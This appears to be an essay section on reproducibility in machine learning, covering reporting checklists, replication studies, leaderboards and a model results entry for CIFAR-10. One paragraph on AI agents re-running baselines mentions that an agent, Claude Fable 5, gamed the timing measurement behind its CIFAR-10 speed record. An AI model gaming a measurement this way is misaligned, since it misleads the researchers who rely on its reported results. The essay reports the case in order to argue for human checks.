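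### What makes a paper repeatable

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, took 100 papers from each of four meetings of two general AI conferences between 2013 and 2016. Of the 400 papers, 325 contained experiments. They checked each of these for 16 items in three groups:

- **Method:** the problem, the objective, the research method, the research questions and pseudocode.
- **Data:** the training, validation and test sets, and the results themselves, such as the predicted classes.
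- **Experiment:** the hypothesis, the prediction, the hardware, the software versions, the settings, and the code for both the method and the experiment.

No paper covered everything. The average score over the three groups was 24%, rising from 21% for papers from 2013 and 2014 to 27% for those from 2016.

For six of the items, a paper got credit only if it stated the item explicitly, for example by calling its problem "the problem". Gundersen later wrote in an OECD essay that only 6% of the papers stated their research questions and 5% their hypotheses. A CIFAR paper with pseudocode, public training and test images, a full list of hyperparameters and the name of its GPU would score 33%. None of the 16 items covers seeds, the number of runs or error bars, so even a perfect score would not make a paper's accuracy comparable with another's.

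The papers in this survey stated, on average, 26% of the five method items. Later papers cite the survey for the claim that only 26% of AI research is reproducible, but Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to repeat any of the experiments.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote new code without looking at the authors' own, and succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%). Success normally meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. As a last resort, Raff accepted results within 10% of the published ones, so a published accuracy of 95% would pass at 85.5%. The study is therefore little help in judging the half-point gaps in CIFAR tables.

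Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Ten were at the 5% level, and eight would remain after a correction for 26 tests. Readability had the strongest relationship, but Raff measured it by how many readings it took to implement the method, so it partly measures the outcome. Papers that stated their hyperparameters, either as final values or as the range searched and the method of choosing, were also reproduced more often. Neither stating the hardware nor publishing code was significantly associated with success.

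Raff's result for code shows only that papers with public code were not significantly easier to rebuild from their text, because Raff never used the authors' code and excluded any paper whose code Raff had seen before reproducing it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a replication study of 30 highly cited AI papers, is better evidence on whether code helps those who use it, because the team used the original materials where they existed. The team fully or partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. One experiment led to a different conclusion even though the team repeated exactly the same analysis.

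### What the rules demand

In 2019 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, introduced a code policy, a checklist and a reproducibility challenge (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*). Under the policy, the conference expected but did not require code with accepted papers that present experiments with a new algorithm.

Authors had to complete the checklist at submission and again for the final version, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. The items included the range of hyperparameters tried, the method of choosing among them, the number of evaluation runs, clearly defined error bars, and a description of the computers used.

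In the current version, authors print their answers in the paper with a short justification for each. The item on statistics covers error bars "or other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". Under the guidelines reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the data split or the initial weights, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.20 points, the standard error is only 0.06, so a reader who mistakes it for the standard deviation will think the runs varied about a third as much as they did.

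Other checklists cover other parts of an experiment. The 2019 paper *Show Your Work*, which introduced the expected best validation score, also includes a checklist for experiments that involve a hyperparameter search. REFORMS, published in 2024 by 19 researchers from several disciplines, is a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning to study subjects such as disease or elections, with special emphasis on test data that leaks into training. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives a shorter minimum list.

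| Rules | Seeds and runs | Error bars | Tuning | Compute and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2019 | Number of evaluation runs | Clearly defined error bars, with a mean and a measure of spread | Range tried, method of choosing, final values | Description of the computers |
| NeurIPS checklist, current | What varied between the runs | Error bars or a significance test, with the method of calculation | Hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | Type of computer, memory, time per run and in total |
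| *Show Your Work* | No separate item | Summary statistics, such as mean and variance | Bounds, number of trials, method of choosing, best values | Computers and average running time |
| REFORMS | No separate item | Uncertainty of each measure, and reasons for any test used | Method of choosing, final values | Description of the computers |
| *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* | Number of runs and the seeds | Not on the minimum list, but the guide teaches confidence intervals | The procedure, which must also apply to the baselines | Hardware |

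Only the last row requires the same tuning procedure for the baselines as for the new method. REFORMS comes closest among the others because it requires authors to justify their choice of baselines. Neither NeurIPS checklist has an item on whether authors trained a baseline themselves or copied its accuracy. Authors can therefore answer every item truthfully and still compare the mean of ten tuned runs with a single figure from an old paper.

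Badges and challenges instead rely on someone else to check the work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards badges for making materials available and for results that another team has obtained. It distinguishes results obtained with the original materials from those obtained without them. The badges have no rules about tuning or the number of seeds.

In the NeurIPS challenge, volunteers, many of them students on university courses, each chose an accepted paper and tried to repeat its results. They claimed 173 papers in 2019, and reviewers assessed 84 reports, covering about 6% of the accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues declined to turn the reports into a reproducibility score because most findings were too detailed to reduce to a score.

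### Whether the rules changed anything

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, the year of the programme. Part of this rise would probably have happened anyway, since ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that encouraged code but did not expect it. Pineau and colleagues say they have no firm evidence that the programme improved the papers.

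Pineau and colleagues could check only the answer about code against a second opinion. About 40% of authors said that they had provided code with the first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The other 28.5% are not necessarily false answers, because reviewers may have missed a link. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the remaining answers as an open question.

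Some answers look doubtful even without being checked. The answer on error bars was "not applicable" for 36% of the submissions, although only 9% had theory as their main subject. Even if every theory paper gave that answer, at least a quarter of all submissions were papers from other areas that gave it too.

Reviewers made limited use of the new information. When NeurIPS surveyed them, they answered 5,298 times that the paper came with code, 2,255 times that they had looked at it, and 1,315 times that it had helped with the review. About a third of reviewers (34%) found the checklist useful. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to be accepted more often, but this could be because stronger papers also have better documentation.

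Shared code can also fail to protect the experiment it documents. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, made one small change at a time to research repositories and then ran a check that each repository already had, such as a test suite or a documented example. There were four kinds of change:

- raising a random seed by one
- letting a software package update beyond its fixed version
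- no longer keeping the class proportions equal when splitting the data
- adding one fold to a cross-validation

Shulepov chose the repositories, changes and checks before running anything. Of 39 cases, only 13 ran at first, and repairs to the software environment brought the total to 24. One change had no effect. The checks detected two of the other 23, both package updates. In the main batch, they detected none of the five changes to seeds, four changes to data splits or three changes to the number of folds.

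With only 23 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 28%. A missed change also does not mean that a published result is wrong. A conclusion should hold under a new seed, and many of the checks only tested whether the program ran to the end. But a passing check on a repository does not show that its code still contains the settings behind the published accuracy.

### Leaderboards after Papers With Code

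Papers With Code, which collected results from published papers, covered more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *papers with code*. After Meta closed it in July 2025, the old address led to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The data stayed public, but nobody updates the old CIFAR-10 table. The revived site that Niels launched in May 2026 has tables with several metrics per benchmark. It began with prominent recent papers, so it does not yet replace the old site as a source for the many older, less prominent results.

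A leaderboard encourages readers to compare figures from different training recipes, but it also makes weak baselines easy to spot. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Graph machine learning trains networks on data such as molecules and citation links. In 67.1% of the papers Ritzert analysed, at least one result was significantly below a figure that another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published figure would at least halve the method's gap to the record.

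The 67.1% is probably somewhat too high. Ritzert compared each result with the best published figure, which tends to come from a lucky run, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If a paper contains ten results that are truly as good as the published ones, at least one will be flagged by chance about 22% of the time. When neither paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. Some of the figures may also come from different evaluation rules. The rates were lower for a group of datasets whose organisers keep a public leaderboard, which suggests that authors use better baselines when they can look them up.

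Ritzert's program reads papers and does not train networks, so it can show that a baseline is low but not why. AI agents that train networks can investigate the reason. Training on CIFAR already took little compute. People spent most of their time on these experiments getting old code to work, and agents can now do much of that. Claude Fable 5, for example, started from another group's code when it set its CIFAR-10 speed record.

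A person still has to check the result. An agent that re-trains a competitor's method could leave out a step the method needs, as in the vision-transformer replication without pretraining, and produce the sort of weak baseline the re-run was meant to prevent. It could also game the measurement, as Fable did with the clock. A sensible safeguard is to accept an agent's baseline only once its accuracy comes close to the original paper's.

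### Objections to the rules

The most common complaint about repeated runs is how much compute they take. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), on training language models across many machines, reports single runs and explains in its checklist that repeating full runs often takes too much compute. It instead tests whether the same trends appear with different numbers of machines and model sizes. This is a reasonable substitute, because a lucky seed is unlikely to produce the same trend every time.

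The argument is much weaker for CIFAR. Thirty runs of a ResNet-18 take three and a half hours on one GPU. A laboratory without that much GPU time could use Jordan's recipe for 94% accuracy, which finishes 100 runs in less than six minutes. Erkek and colleagues acknowledge that using several seeds would be more rigorous and would take little compute on CIFAR-10 because training is short, but their results appear to come from one run.

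Tuning takes more compute than repeating runs, which puts small laboratories at a disadvantage. The reporting rules reduce this disadvantage only if reviewers compare methods at the same number of trials, which they can do when papers report the expected best validation score. Authors can also share the predicted class of each of the 10,000 test images without any extra training. The file takes up a few kilobytes and lets any reader run McNemar's test against another network. Gundersen and Kjensmo found that few papers shared results of this kind.

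Another complaint is that authors fill in the checklist without changing how they work. In support of this, 36% of authors marked error bars as "not applicable", and only a small share of reviewers found the checklist useful. Medicine gives more reason for hope, as Pineau and colleagues cite evidence that CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, made reports more complete on 22 items.

The justifications in the current NeurIPS checklist also help, because they give readers more information than the answers alone. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "No" to the item on error bars, but explains that it used three seeds and that its table gives both the average and the best result for each method, so readers know which figures to use. For normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

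Significance tests can mislead when a paper runs many of them without correction. In the audit of defect prediction, 46 of 101 studies used significance tests, and only 28 of those adjusted for multiple comparisons. If a paper makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no method is really better, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Authors can avoid this by correcting for the number of tests and by reporting the size of each gap with a confidence interval, not just a p-value.

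A correctly run significance test can still support a wrong conclusion, because a test over seeds accounts only for random variation between seeds. Laine and Aila's baseline had an error rate 14 percentage points higher than the same network in a later paper. If both teams had trained 100 networks, a test would have found the gain over that baseline highly significant. Only the items on tuning address this problem, and only if authors apply them to the baseline too.

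Sharing code raises a similar concern, which Pineau and colleagues call the replication of mistakes. Anyone who re-runs faulty code repeats the fault, as happened when metric-learning papers copied low baseline scores from one 2016 paper. But readers can find a fault in public code, as Musgrave and colleagues did, which they could not do from a number in a table.

### A results entry that meets the rules

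The entry below is invented, but its numbers are realistic. It describes a test of whether a new augmentation, A, improves a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and covers every column of the table of rules above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with A | Mean 95.63%, standard deviation 0.15 points, 30 seeds |
| Accuracy without A | Mean 95.41%, standard deviation 0.15 points, 30 seeds |
| Difference | 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.30; A scored higher in 25 of 30 pairs of runs |
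| What the interval covers | Initial weights, image order and random augmentation, but not the hyperparameter search or the choice of test images |
| Data | Official split and no extra images; 5,000 training images held out during the search, then all 50,000 used for the final runs |
| Network | ResNet-18 with 3-by-3 filters in the first layer, moving one pixel at a time, and no first pooling layer; 11.17 million weights |
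| Training recipe | SGD with momentum 0.9, batches of 128, 200 epochs, learning rate falling linearly to zero, random crops and mirroring |
| Tuning | For each version, 20 random trials; learning rate from 0.01 to 0.5 and weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.002, both on a logarithmic scale; best validation accuracy at the last epoch |
| Chosen settings | Learning rate 0.10 and weight decay 0.0004 with A; 0.12 and 0.0005 without it |
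| Scoring | Last epoch, with no averaging over altered test images; test set used only for the 60 final runs |
| Source of the baseline | Trained for this comparison; the published 95.55% for a ResNet-18 is for context only |
| Compute | One Nvidia A100, seven minutes per run; 100 runs in 11.7 hours, plus 3.5 hours for 30 abandoned early runs |
| Software | PyTorch 2.2 in a published container, with default non-deterministic routines |
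| Released files | Code, seeds, results of all 100 runs, and the 60 final networks' predictions for each test image |

A wins 83% of the paired runs, and resampling the pairs gives a range from 70% to 97%. The paired runs therefore also pass the test based on the probability of outperforming, because the lower end of the range is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%.

The abstract could then give the result in one sentence: "Augmentation A raised mean accuracy from 95.41% to 95.63% over 30 seeds, with equal tuning for both versions." Readers who want to reuse the 95.41% as a baseline can see from the entry that it comes from a 200-epoch recipe without test-time averaging, so a network trained with Cutout or scored on six copies of each image needs a new baseline.

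The weakest part of the entry is its single search for each version. A lucky search would favour one version in all 30 of its runs, and the interval would not reflect that. Repeating the search for every pair of runs would take 1,260 training runs, or about 147 hours on the same GPU. It would take less compute to repeat each search twice with new random trials and report whether the gap stays close to 0.22 points.
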